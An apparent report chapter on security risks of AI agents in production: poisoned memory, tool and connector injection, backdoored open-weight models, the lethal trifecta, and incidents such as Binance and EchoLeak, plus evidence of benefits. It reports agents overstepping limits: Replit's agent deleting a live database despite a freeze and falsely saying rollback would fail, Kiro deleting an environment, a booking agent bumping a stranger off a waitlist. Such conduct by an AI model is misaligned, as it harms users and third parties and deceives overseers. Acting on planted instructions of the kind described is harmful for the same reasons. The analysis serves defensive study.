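A credential, such as a password or an access token, proves that a program is allowed to use a service. The service checks the credential but not the task, so it can't detect when an agent uses more access than its task needs. Such overuse usually exposes confidential data before it causes other harm.

Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, can read users' Gmail, Google Docs and calendar if they allow it. In July 2026 the company Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could fake a user's click and so start one of the assistant's nine built-in tasks, including reading mail (The Next Web, *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days*, 2026). This makes Claude for Chrome a confused deputy, because an extension with no access to the mail could use the assistant's access.

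According to The Hacker News (2026), an extension can do this only if it can already run scripts on Claude's website, and in the default mode the user still has to approve the task. Only people who had switched on "Act without asking" could lose data silently. These conditions are narrower than The Next Web reported when it wrote that any extension could do this. Anthropic had restricted outside callers to a fixed set of tasks in May, after an earlier flaw, but Manifold found the remaining gap still open eight releases later.

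The security researcher Johann Rehberger describes a chain of three links: an injection, a confused deputy, and a tool call that runs automatically. Requiring a person to approve each call can break the last link. But a list of approved tools gives little protection if the agent can edit it. Willison notes in *The Summer of Johann* that in several of Rehberger's demonstrations, a coding agent used a permitted file-writing tool to change its own settings and add more dangerous tools to its approved list.

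### Permissions checked once and then reused

Most services ask for consent when the user first connects an app, then accept the same token for weeks or months, even for purposes the user never agreed to. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* describes a flaw of this kind that Zenity Labs, another security company, found in OpenAI's Workspace Agents. A manipulated link could create a new agent under an employee's account. The agent took on the employee's identity, reused the app permissions the employee had already granted, and skipped the approval steps meant to protect sensitive actions. It checked the attacker's inbox for orders every five minutes. Such an agent endangers both confidentiality and integrity because it can do whatever the employee's apps allow.

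A connector can also change after the user approves it. PromptArmor followed 2,517 connectors for six weeks and found that 931 changed their tools, permissions or other features. Users were rarely notified or asked to consent again. Twenty-one connectors that could only read data gained tools to create, edit or delete it. Dropbox's connector went from eight tools to 24, and the number marked as destructive in OpenAI's or Anthropic's directories rose from zero to four.

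PromptArmor's headline figure of one change every nine minutes is a total across all the connectors. Nearly two thirds of them did not change, and fewer than 1% went from read-only to write access. At those rates, a company with ten connectors could expect about four to change within six weeks, though often only the wording of a description would change.

### Memory that carries planted text into later sessions

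Because a model keeps nothing between calls, developers add memory systems that save notes from one session and supply them in the next. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark from researchers at Microsoft and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, describe this with two operations:

*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ)

*c*ₜ₊₁ = *ρ*(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ₊₁)

At the end of each session, the system updates its memory using the full record of the session. When the user makes the next request, the system retrieves notes that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input. The record includes everything the agent read, so a stranger's email can end up in the notes. In the paper's example, an email falsely claims that the user wants copies of invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the claim as the user's preference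 and leak every invoice from then on.

Saving a note can also remove the record of where the information came from. "An unknown sender wrote that Priya has a new address" may become "Priya's address is …", which looks the same as something the user said. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested email assistants with attacks that included a false change of address like this one. The assistants stored about 98% of the planted items, and about 60% later affected what they did. The false address compromises integrity first, then confidentiality once mail meant for Priya goes to the attacker.

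Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They planted text once, in a tool result the agent read during its first task, and then gave the agent ordinary tasks. The text affected at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the system. When another model refined the text for each system, the range rose to 30% to 71%.

These attacks can have little visible effect at first. In only 19% of runs with a memory system called A-MEM, the refined text changed the agent's behaviour in the session where the agent read it, but it affected 44% of all later tasks. A company that tested only for immediate effects would miss most of the harm. Planted text also spreads, because an agent that acts on a false note may record what it did and so create a second note. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems. Deleting the original may therefore not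 be enough, and several consistent notes can look like an established practice.

A fuller memory weakens the attack because planted notes compete with genuine ones. In another test, the agent began with about 50 harmless past conversations and then did four kinds of tasks. The planted text affected at most 5.3% of later tasks on any system, though many runs still had at least one affected task.

| Memory system | Questions about genuine past conversations answered correctly | Runs in which planted text affected a later task |
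|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 76.9% | 31.5% |
| Memora | 75.0% | 45.2% |
| Graphiti | 70.2% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 65.2% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 64.4% | 21.8% |

The two systems that were best at recalling genuine conversations were also the most vulnerable. Five systems are too few to establish a rule, and Mem0 doesn't fit the pattern well. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of how attackers poison agents' memories, plausibly attributes the trade-off to saving and retrieving text readily, which helps an agent with long tasks but also gives planted text more chances to be stored and recalled.

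The Next Web's second case comes from *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which used a stricter test. An attack counted as a success only if a single email made the agent store a false memory, the agent's reply didn't reveal this, and the memory changed the agent's behaviour in a later session. Emails written by a model trained for the purpose succeeded in 87.5% of 56 cases against OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, running GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models resist injection better, so the rates may be lower today.

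Both figures come from tests in which the agent checked the inbox by itself in the background. When a user asked OpenClaw to check the mail, the attack succeeded 75% of the time. That rate fell to 1.8% when the user also asked the agent to report what it had checked and done. The agent still stored the false memory in 68% of cases, but its report nearly always revealed the attack.

An agent's memory can breach confidentiality even without an attacker. Syed and colleagues give the example of an agent that recalls one user's health details in another session. A shop whose agent keeps one set of notes for all customers runs the same risk.

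### Third-party tools and the Model Context Protocol

In the first section's account of tools, the shop's own developer wrote the description of each tool. With connectors, another company usually writes it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for supplying tools in this way. Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* explains it with a calendar, and the steps are roughly these:

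1. The calendar's supplier runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools such as "create event", each with a description in plain language.
2. The chatbot's software, called the client, fetches the list and puts the descriptions into the model's input.
3. When the model calls a tool, the client passes the call to the server, which runs it and returns the result.

The tool descriptions in step 2 are outside text, and the model reads them before it chooses a tool. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) covers tool-poisoning attacks, in which someone hides instructions in a tool's description or settings. The model receives all the tools' descriptions in one input, so a description from one supplier can influence how the model uses another supplier's tools. For example, a poisoned weather tool could affect what the model does with the user's email, which puts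 both confidentiality and integrity at risk.

PromptArmor's study found that in six weeks, suppliers rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions and 283 connectors began using a new field that places their instructions directly in ChatGPT's input. Most of these instructions help the model use the connector well. One connector, from a company called Aleph, includes an instruction to submit feedback whenever a tool gives poor results, and PromptArmor warns that the feedback could include the user's data. The study reports no malicious changes, but it is evidence that attackers could make them.

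A connector can also pass data to companies the user has never heard of. According to PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI*, 189 of the 487 connectors in Claude's directory appear to call a second AI service. The Next Web reports that a search through Zoom's connector may send the query to any of ten outside AI providers.

The model itself may come from a third party, as with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security company Semgrep needed ten tainted training examples, about an hour and less than £75 to make an open-weight model write code with a hidden security hole. David Kaplan of the security firm Origin built a model that secretly sends data out through an email tool. Filters on incoming text can't catch such behaviour because the attacker put it into the model before the company installed it.

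### Agents that trust other agents

Suppose a shop splits its refund work between two agents, one that reads emails and one that pays. A customer falsely claims that a manager has approved a $900 refund, and the first agent writes in its summary that the refund is approved. The second agent never sees the email, so the customer's claim reaches it as a report from the first agent. If the second agent pays, the shop has suffered a breach of integrity, even though nobody outside the shop contacted that agent directly.

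There is less evidence about connections between agents than about the other connections. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), a security vendor's digest, summarises a study in which agents carried out harmful tasks once told that another agent had already approved them. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, surveyed research published mainly between 2022 and 2025 and found that work on protecting single models was well established, while research on risks between agents was still largely exploratory.

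### Loops that exhaust paid resources

An agent that fails at a task may keep trying, and every attempt costs money. As an illustration, Syed and colleagues describe a loop that makes 10,000 unintended calls to an outside service. An attacker can cause such a loop by sending the agent a problem it can't solve.

Costs can grow much faster than the number of steps, because the software normally resends the whole conversation each time. If every step adds *a* tokens, the model has processed this many after *n* steps:

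*a* + 2*a* + … + *na* = *an*(*n* + 1)/2

If each step adds 2,000 tokens and resends all the earlier ones, ten steps use 110,000 tokens and 100 steps use 10.1 million, so ten times as many steps cost about 92 times as much. In practice, shortened histories and discounts for repeated text reduce the bill. A limit on turns ends each loop, but an attacker can send another email. If the shop then reaches its spending cap, the agent stops for everyone, including honest customers.

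### The lethal trifecta

Some connections are much more dangerous together than apart. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, June 2025) names three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can place text in the untrusted content that makes the model fetch private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft.

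Even a minor feature can let data out. A tool that loads an image from a web address is enough, because the request for the image can carry data, and so is a link that the user might click. Willison lists many products in which researchers had found the combination. The companies usually fixed them by blocking the route that data could leave by, but he thinks this does little to help people who assemble their own set of tools. MCP encourages them to do so, and no single supplier is responsible for the combination. A single connector can also provide the whole combination. The MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, could read public comments that anyone can write, open the user's private code, and publish changes that contained it.

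Applied to the refund shop, the test separates the designs clearly:

| Design | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out | Harm possible without a way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (b) Bounded model call | None beyond the email itself | Yes, the email | No, two values go back to the program | A wrong order number or amount, which the program checks |
| (c) Refund agent | Any order it can look up | Yes, emails and notes on orders | Yes, replies to customers | False refunds |
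| (d) Agent that also runs the database | Every customer's details | Yes, emails and any customer record | Yes, replies to customers | False refunds, and altered or deleted records |

The shop could make (c) safer by letting the agent look up only the sender's own orders and reply only to the address on the account. An attacker then couldn't steal other customers' data, but could still try to get a false refund.

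The last column shows the limit of Willison's test, which covers only data theft. An agent can destroy data without being able to send it out. Siu and colleagues mention attackers who make an agent delete live data under the pretext of debugging, or redirect funds to another account. If the shop removed the reply tool from (d), the agent would no longer have all three parts of the trifecta, but one email could still make it delete the customer database.

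The three parts also needn't be present at the same time. An agent might read a hostile web page on Monday, save a note from it, and act on that note on Thursday while handling private files. In four of the five memory systems that Yang and colleagues tested, text planted during one kind of work affected tasks of another kind. A company that checks each task separately would miss this. A connector can also supply the missing part after the company has approved it, by gaining a tool for sending email.

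### What is new

Many of these risks also exist in ordinary software. Programs have long held broader credentials than they need, relied on old permissions, installed suppliers' updates without review, and run up bills in endless loops. Zenity regards its attack on Workspace Agents as a descendant of cross-site request forgery, in which a link makes a logged-in person's browser send a request they didn't intend. Poisoned memory has a precedent in websites that stored an attacker's comment and later ran code hidden in it.

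The Next Web argues that its four July cases share one flaw, and that in each the model behaved properly while the systems around it failed. That fits Claude for Chrome, where the missing check on clicks was an ordinary programming error, but not the poisoned open-weight model, which was itself faulty. PromptArmor's work doesn't fit either, because it recorded changes to connectors without breaking into anything.

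The newer risks arise where plain language can direct a system's actions, as code does. Developers stopped stored comments from running as code by making browsers treat them as text. The same fix doesn't work for a model's memories, tool descriptions and messages from other agents, because they are useful only if they influence what the model does. An agent can also choose a harmful action that neither a programmer nor an attacker specified, such as deleting every file with "old" in its name.

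Agents also make old mistakes more dangerous. Suppose the refund program in design (a) holds an administrator's password for the customer database, which it doesn't need. It will still run only the few commands its developers wrote, unless an attacker finds a flaw in the code, so the mistake might cause no harm for years. If the shop gives the same password to the agent in design (d), anyone who can mislead the agent with an email may be able to do everything the password allows.

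## What has gone wrong in live systems?

Most published attack success rates come from tests. Far fewer cases of real harm have been documented, and they are harder to interpret because an AI tool is usually only one of several things that failed.

### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. It may be the largest financial theft ever. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a hacking group that works for the North Korean state, and North Korea denied involvement.

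Binance published its initial findings on 3 November. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, sets out the route the company described. In outline, it went like this:

1. In June, an engineer who helped run Binance's wallets clicked a malicious search advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software on a Mac. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned who worked on the wallet team.
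2. In September, someone posing as a project director approached a second engineer through a genuine job site. At the end of the second interview, the engineer downloaded a test assignment onto a work computer. It contained malware that Binance's security software did not recognise, and the malware replaced part of a development tool with a version that took orders from the attackers.
3. On 20 October, the attackers used this computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet engineers. One was the engineer from June, whose new computer held a deployment token, which is a credential for starting programs on the company's servers.
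4. On 29 October, they logged on to the other wallet engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials to start a program of their own, and triggered the theft.

The attackers took the money from hot wallets, which stay online so that an exchange can pay its customers quickly. Five of these wallets sent out 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, in four minutes. The first round of transfers came to almost $400 million, according to Greig's *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (2026), and another $1.4 billion in bitcoin left after an internal alert had prompted an investigation. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) puts the last transfer nearly four hours after the first. Binance suspended withdrawals, but this did not stop all the transfers, and it lost time working out how to revoke the attackers' authorisations during the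 theft.

Binance's *Security Incident Update*, issued within hours of the theft, reported no evidence that anyone had obtained the wallets' private keys, the secret numbers that authorise payments. The attackers did not need to copy the keys, because they got Binance's internal signing service to use them to sign the attackers' transfers. The service was therefore a confused deputy, though nothing in Binance's account suggests that it contained an AI model.

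Binance and its partners froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, leaving roughly $3.5 billion unfrozen. The company apologised, said it was repaying every customer who lost money, and hired an outside security firm to check its findings. Its chief executive, Richard Teng, said the theft was not the result of "one mistake or one breach".

### Could the theft have happened without the AI tool?

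Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the AI tool was the only new element in the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other elements as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," he said. Security experts have spent years asking what hackers can do with AI, but he thinks far fewer have asked what hackers can do with the AI tools a victim already has. He calls this the first large incident whose public record raises that second question.

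Press accounts of Binance's findings leave out what the AI tool was for, what it could access and how the attackers used it. The attackers may have fed it misleading text, which would make this a prompt injection. They may have typed requests from the computer they controlled, in which case a tool with wider access than its user would have carried them out. Or they may have found an ordinary bug in the software around the model, in which case the tool's use of AI would hardly matter. Binance rebuilt the tool together with its access controls, so access was probably part of the problem.

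The attackers could probably have managed without it. In June they used only an advertisement to get onto the computer of the wallet engineer whose token they later stole. They were also persistent. Binance says it blocked 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026. Greig notes that the tactics resemble those used in dozens of earlier North Korean attacks. In one of these, earlier in the year, hackers used fake companies to take $290 million from the crypto platform Drift.

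On the other hand, Binance had closed off the access that the attackers gained in June, and only a limited number of its engineers can reach the wallets directly. The attackers had access to one computer and needed a way to reach the others. *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (The Korea Herald, 2026) reports that Binance described the AI tool as the springboard from which they reached the deployment token. Without the tool, they would have needed another way to reach the token, and each further attempt would have given Binance another chance to notice them.

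The AI tool was part of the attackers' route, but the evidence doesn't establish that they needed it. The theft could probably have happened without the tool, though perhaps later or with a greater risk of discovery.

Controls at the other stages would have helped whether or not the tool existed. Segal's main advice is to run unvetted code on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that can be deleted after use. That would have stopped the September stage with very little effort, even if the engineer suspected nothing. Near the end of the route, the signing service let almost $400 million through in the first round, whatever limits it had. A $200 cap on a shop's refund tool is the kind of protection that was missing or too weak here, and it works the same way against a thief, a misled model and a careless employee.

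Some coverage gives AI a larger role than the evidence supports. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) blames the theft on "vibe coding", or getting a model to write software from plain-language requests, because the engineer in June was trying to install a popular AI coding tool. But the malware was in Homebrew, which people use to install many kinds of programs, and the engineer could have picked up the same malware while installing a text editor. No account of the theft mentions a flaw in code that a model had written.

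### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak is almost the reverse of the Binance case. The model was essential to the attack, and there are no known victims.

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions about their work by searching the emails, documents and chats they have permission to open and adding relevant passages to the model's input. In June 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, disclosed a flaw that let an outsider steal some of this material by sending a single email. The employee didn't have to click anything. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the search could bring up the email along with confidential documents. Instructions in the email could then make the model put confidential data into the web address of an image, and the data would leave the company when the employee's software tried to load the image.

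All three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta were present: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Aim Labs found a way past each of Microsoft's safeguards: a filter for injected text, a mechanism that removed outside links from answers, and a list of approved sites from which images could load.

If each of three such defences stops 90% of attacks and they fail independently, one attack in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) gets past all three. That figure applies to attackers who try things at random. A researcher who studies the defences one at a time and finds a weakness in each can exploit all three in a single email, which will work nearly every time until somebody fixes one of the weaknesses.

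Microsoft rated the flaw critical, scoring its severity at 9.3 out of 10. It fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said that no customers had been affected. The flaw stayed open from January, when Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft, until the fix was complete in May.

Microsoft's statement deserves some weight because the company runs the service and can search its records for signs of an attack. But it also has an obvious interest in the answer, and a customer would find little evidence of a successful theft. The email could sit unopened in the inbox, and the stolen data would leave in what looked like a routine request for an image. Nobody has reported a victim, but a careful attacker might have stolen data without the victims noticing.

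The same email would have done nothing without Copilot, because no ordinary mail program reads a stranger's message, fetches related confidential files and writes something based on both. The leak through an image, however, is a problem that predates language models. Marketing companies have long used hidden images to learn who opens their emails.

### Criminal use of indirect injection

Researchers found EchoLeak and most of the other well-known injections of 2025. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were also developing tools to use indirect injection against AI agents.

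In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described live web pages that contained hidden instructions for AI systems. One page promoted a scam, and its hidden text was meant to get it past an automated ad reviewer. Google researchers searched a large public archive of web pages and reported in April that many of the prompt injections they found were pranks, attempts to influence search results, or efforts to keep AI systems from using a site. The malicious ones were mostly crude, but they became about a third more common between November 2025 and February 2026.

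Legitimate companies have also tried to plant favourable notes about themselves in AI assistants' memories. In February 2026 Microsoft reported more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies put them in "Summarise with AI" buttons on their websites. When a visitor pressed one, the button sent the assistant a request for a summary, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Researchers have tested similar planted memories in the laboratory. The practice probably breaks no criminal law, but it could bias the advice the visitor gets months later about which software or health product to buy.

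Hidden text on a page proves that someone attempted an attack. To confirm that a crime caused a loss, an investigator also needs a victim and a log linking the text to the model's actions. Few published cases include all of this. One of the clearest, from February 2026, was an attack on the release pipeline of the coding assistant Cline, which is a software development system rather than a live customer service.

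Confirmed cases may be scarce because criminals rarely attempt injections. The Binance hackers needed only a fake job and some malware to get inside, and thieves have little reason to learn a new technique while old ones are still so profitable. Many companies also restrict what their agents can do, which limits how much an attacker could gain from an injection. But successful injections are also easy to miss. If a customer tricks the refund agent into paying $80 instead of $40, the shop's records contain an ordinary refund approved by its own agent. Staff would have to read the original email to notice the problem, and the shop installed the agent so that they wouldn't have to read those emails.

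If criminals are holding back because other methods are cheaper, attacks should increase as agents gain the power to move more money, but if victims are not noticing attacks, the increase may have started already.

### Replit's deleted database

Some of the best-documented failures involved no attacker. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting publicly about the experiment as he went.

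The agent could write code and run commands on the application's live database. Lemkin had told it to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the contents of the database, including records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. When he asked about restoring the data, the agent replied that Replit's rollback feature would not work in this case, but he tried it and it worked.

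Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and announced work on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

The AI agent caused the loss in the sense that it issued the command that deleted the data. But Lemkin's order to stop was only text in the agent's input, like the refund policy in design (c), and did not change the agent's database access. Removing write access during the freeze would have blocked the command whatever the model produced. Replit's own remedy also restricts what the agent can do, by having it work on a separate copy of the data so that it cannot delete the original.

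The agent's explanation that it had "panicked", which many news reports focused on, is weak evidence of what went wrong. A model asked to explain a mistake generates a plausible explanation without access to any record of its earlier calculations. The agent's false answer about the rollback matters more, because it could have made a temporary loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it. An operator whose agent has just caused damage should check the database and its backups to find out how extensive it is, rather than rely on the agent's account.

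The case also shows that development-time use and production use can overlap. Lemkin was using Replit's agent to write software, which is its intended purpose. But once the agent could change live data, it was operating in the production system, and its mistakes took effect immediately.

Models have improved a great deal since July 2025, so the frequency of such errors then is weak evidence of how often today's agents make them. But the arrangement that let one command destroy the data didn't depend on the quality of the model, and a similar arrangement led to the next case, at a far more experienced company.

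### Kiro and the AWS interruption

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had gone down for 13 hours the previous December after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the agent had chosen to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on.

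Amazon published a reply confirming the interruption but blaming user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. The engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon called the involvement of AI a coincidence and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that it had received no customer enquiries about it. The newspaper also reported a second disruption involving another AI tool, but Amazon denied that this had affected AWS.

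The two sides therefore agree that an interruption took place and that an engineer was using Kiro. They disagree about the cause, and a little arithmetic helps to show why. Let *c* be the probability that an agent issues a destructive command during a task, and *g* the probability that the permissions let such a command through. The chance of damage per task is

*c* × *g*

A company whose engineers give their agents 20,000 tasks a day will suffer damage about once every five days if *c* is one in 100,000 and nothing blocks the commands. If its permissions block 99% of the commands, damage will occur about once every 500 days.

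Amazon's explanation concerns *g*, and it is correct but incomplete. The command would have failed if the permissions had been set correctly, but that doesn't show that the AI's involvement was a coincidence. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, but most would have looked for a less drastic way to fix a minor fault. Amazon also said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, which is a claim about *c*, but it did not publish figures that would let an outsider check.

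Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to production, which reduces *g* and would be sensible whichever side is right about *c*. A company can only estimate how often a model will choose something destructive, but it can use ordinary software to make particular actions impossible, as Replit did when it separated its databases.

### A booking agent and someone else's waiting list

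Replit's customer and Amazon's engineers had chosen to let an agent into their systems, but in August 2026 an AI assistant caused problems in the booking system of a gym that had not invited it. Australia's ABC News reported that a user had asked the assistant to book classes. According to a comment published the next day by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the assistant made unapproved changes in the system so that it could reserve classes beyond the period the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

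The loss was tiny, and it fell on a stranger who had no part in the decision to use an agent. ASD describes the behaviour as specification gaming, in which a system finds a shortcut that technically achieves its goal but conflicts with what the user wanted. The user asked for a place in a class and didn't tell the agent not to take somebody else's, just as people who ask a friend to book a class don't think to mention it.

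The agent was the direct cause, but the booking software was probably also at fault. A sound booking program checks the permitted period on every request and doesn't let one customer remove another from a list. The agency doesn't describe the gym's software in detail, but it uses the case to urge companies to scan their programs for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly. It also warns online services that agents might find and exploit such weaknesses quickly and at scale. A human customer could have exploited the same gap, but few people would spend hours probing a gym's website to book a class, whereas an agent may try many approaches in minutes without its user knowing.

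A company that keeps all AI out of its own systems may therefore still have to deal with its customers' agents. Even if the refund shop had chosen design (a), a customer's agent could test the program for weak checks.

For individuals, the agency repeats its advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and it recommends that a person review and approve what they do. Limiting the agent to such tasks would not have prevented this incident, because booking a gym class is already one. Approval could have prevented it, but only if the request for approval mentioned the other customer. The user would have approved a message that said only "Book the 6 p.m. class?"

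### Why nobody knows how common such incidents are

The five main cases differ in kind, and they also became public in different ways.

| Case | Kind | Known loss | Part played by AI | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (2025) | Demonstrated weakness | None | Essential to the attack | Researchers published it after the repair |
| Binance (October 2026) | Attack with loss | About $6.34 billion, of which $2.85 billion was frozen | One link in the route, possibly replaceable | The company disclosed a theft too large to hide |
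| Replit (July 2025) | Accident | A live database, later restored | Issued the command | The customer was posting about his project |
| Kiro (December 2025) | Accident | 13 hours of one AWS service in one region | Reportedly chose the deletion, though Amazon blames permissions | Unnamed sources told a newspaper two months later |
| Gym booking (August 2026) | Accident | One person's place on a waiting list | Chose the action | A broadcaster reported it |

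No operator in these cases volunteered an incident that it could have kept quiet. The table would be shorter if Lemkin had been working in private or if Amazon's staff had not talked to a reporter. Researchers have a strong incentive to publish their findings because doing so earns them credit and customers, but a company that loses $5,000 through its refund agent gains nothing by announcing it.

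An incident has to pass three hurdles before it can appear in a public count. Somebody has to notice it, somebody has to trace it to an AI system, and somebody has to make it public. If *N* is the true number of incidents and *d*, *a* and *p* are the shares that pass each hurdle, then

published cases = *N* × *d* × *a* × *p*

If half of the cases that reach each of the three hurdles pass it, ten published cases imply a true total of 80. If only a tenth pass each time, the total is 10,000. Both rates are plausible, and nobody has good measurements of the pass rate at any of the hurdles.

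Binance illustrates the second hurdle. In its first notice, on 30 October, the company reported a compromised laptop and unauthorised withdrawals but did not mention AI. The internal AI tool appeared only in the findings of 3 November. Investigators had barely started when the first notice came out, so there is no reason to suspect concealment. But a smaller company might have stopped investigating after finding the laptop and recorded the theft as a conventional hack.

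Employees may also have reasons not to report an incident. Segal points out that an employee who runs a malicious file during a job interview can't report it without admitting that they were looking for another job on a company computer. He stresses that he doesn't know whether this happened at Binance. He suggests that employers promise in advance not to punish anyone for such a report. The same reasoning applies to an engineer who gave an agent more access than the rules allowed.

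Public databases can also count too many incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents. One entry, OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026), concerns Coldcard, a device for storing bitcoin. Its Canadian maker, Coinkite, used AI tools to review the device's software. The tools missed a flaw in the way its components interacted, and thieves later stole more than $100 million. The monitor's AI-written summary classifies this as a failure of AI. The review did fail, but human reviewers have also overlooked flaws for decades, and the theft involved no model running in the device. The entry is useful for studying how well AI checks code, but it should not be counted as harm from an embedded model.

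Another entry, OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), describes AI preventing harm, so anyone who counted the monitor's entries without reading them could easily mistake it for an incident. It credits Binance's models with blocking $10.53 billion in risky funds between early 2025 and early 2026. That is more than the October thieves took, but the two figures are hard to compare. Some of the blocked money might have been safe anyway, and other controls might have caught some of the rest.

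Averages are also of very little help to a company that wants to insure its refund agent. The mean loss across the five cases in the table is about $1.3 billion, almost all of it from Binance, where the role of AI is least certain. The median is close to zero.

Even a complete list of incidents would not be enough to calculate an incident rate without knowing how many agents are running and what each has permission to do. Adoption surveys count firms rather than agents, and one firm may run a single assistant with limited permissions while another runs thousands of agents with access to payments. Five prominent cases in about a year and a half could mean that serious failures are rare, or that most never become public.

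## What is gained by running a model in production?

Companies accept these risks mainly because a live model can do work that would otherwise need a person.

### Requests that rules can't anticipate

A program written in advance handles only the inputs its developers thought of. The program in design (a), for example, could not handle the muddled email about the torn jumper. Clinical notes are harder still. A program that searches for "chest pain" will find it in "no chest pain since Tuesday" but miss it in "c/o CP", a common abbreviation for "complains of chest pain".

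OpenAI makes this argument when it recommends agents for work that involves judgement. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about customer service at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users. They write that a support agent typically needs only 5 to 15 tools but meets many unusual cases.

Direct comparisons between rules and models are scarce. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes one, in which fixed rules caught 75% of the security alerts that needed action and a language model caught all of them. But the test had only six invented alerts, so 75% must mean three of the four that needed action, and the model caught only one more than the rules did.

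The bank Nubank gave each new version of an agent a small share of live customer conversations, compared the results with an earlier system, and expanded the use of the versions that did well. The satisfaction score below is based on how likely customers are to recommend the service, and all figures are in percentage points.

| Nubank agent | Change in share of customers who needed no human | Change in satisfaction | Satisfaction compared with expert staff |
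|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | +29 | +37 | −10 |
| Debt management | +2.9 | +40 | −23.6 |
| Credit limits | +7.5 | +4.5 | −7.1 |
| Card management | +4.8 | +38.3 | −1.1 |
| Product explanations | −1.5 | +12.3 | −6.2 |

The card delivery agent answers customers who ask where their card is. The version it replaced could search help articles and transfer the customer to a person, but couldn't look up a delivery. Later versions could track the card and order a new one. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from connecting the agent to more tools, which also increases the harm an attacker can do. The test doesn't show how well an ordinary tracking page with the same data would have done.

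The comparison with staff probably makes the agents look better than they are, because they pass the cases they can't handle to people. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a company can raise an agent's score by transferring frustrated customers sooner. Nubank's own employees ran the tests. They also kept the agents from making irrevocable decisions about credit, debt or limits, so the results come from agents with restricted powers.

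### A randomised experiment at Alibaba

A more rigorous experiment found smaller gains. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied customer service on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, in August 2024. Alibaba ran the experiment and employs one of the five authors. It randomly assigned 302 service workers to supervise an agent that handled standard requests, while 345 others worked without it. The data cover 680,676 chats, including two weeks of chats from before the agent started.

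Average chat time fell by 3.2%, or about 15 seconds on a chat of nearly eight minutes. The effect was so small mainly because only 5.8% of chats were standard enough for the agent. Of the 11,069 chats it handled, it finished 35% without a human. At those rates, an agent would complete about one in 50 of all chats without staff.

Chats the agent finished alone took about half as long as similar ones handled by people. (Wang and colleagues give the reduction as 64.6%, but that is a coefficient on a logarithmic scale and corresponds to about 48%.) Customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, which suggests the agent solved it as often as a person would have, but they rated these chats 0.86 points lower on a five-point scale.

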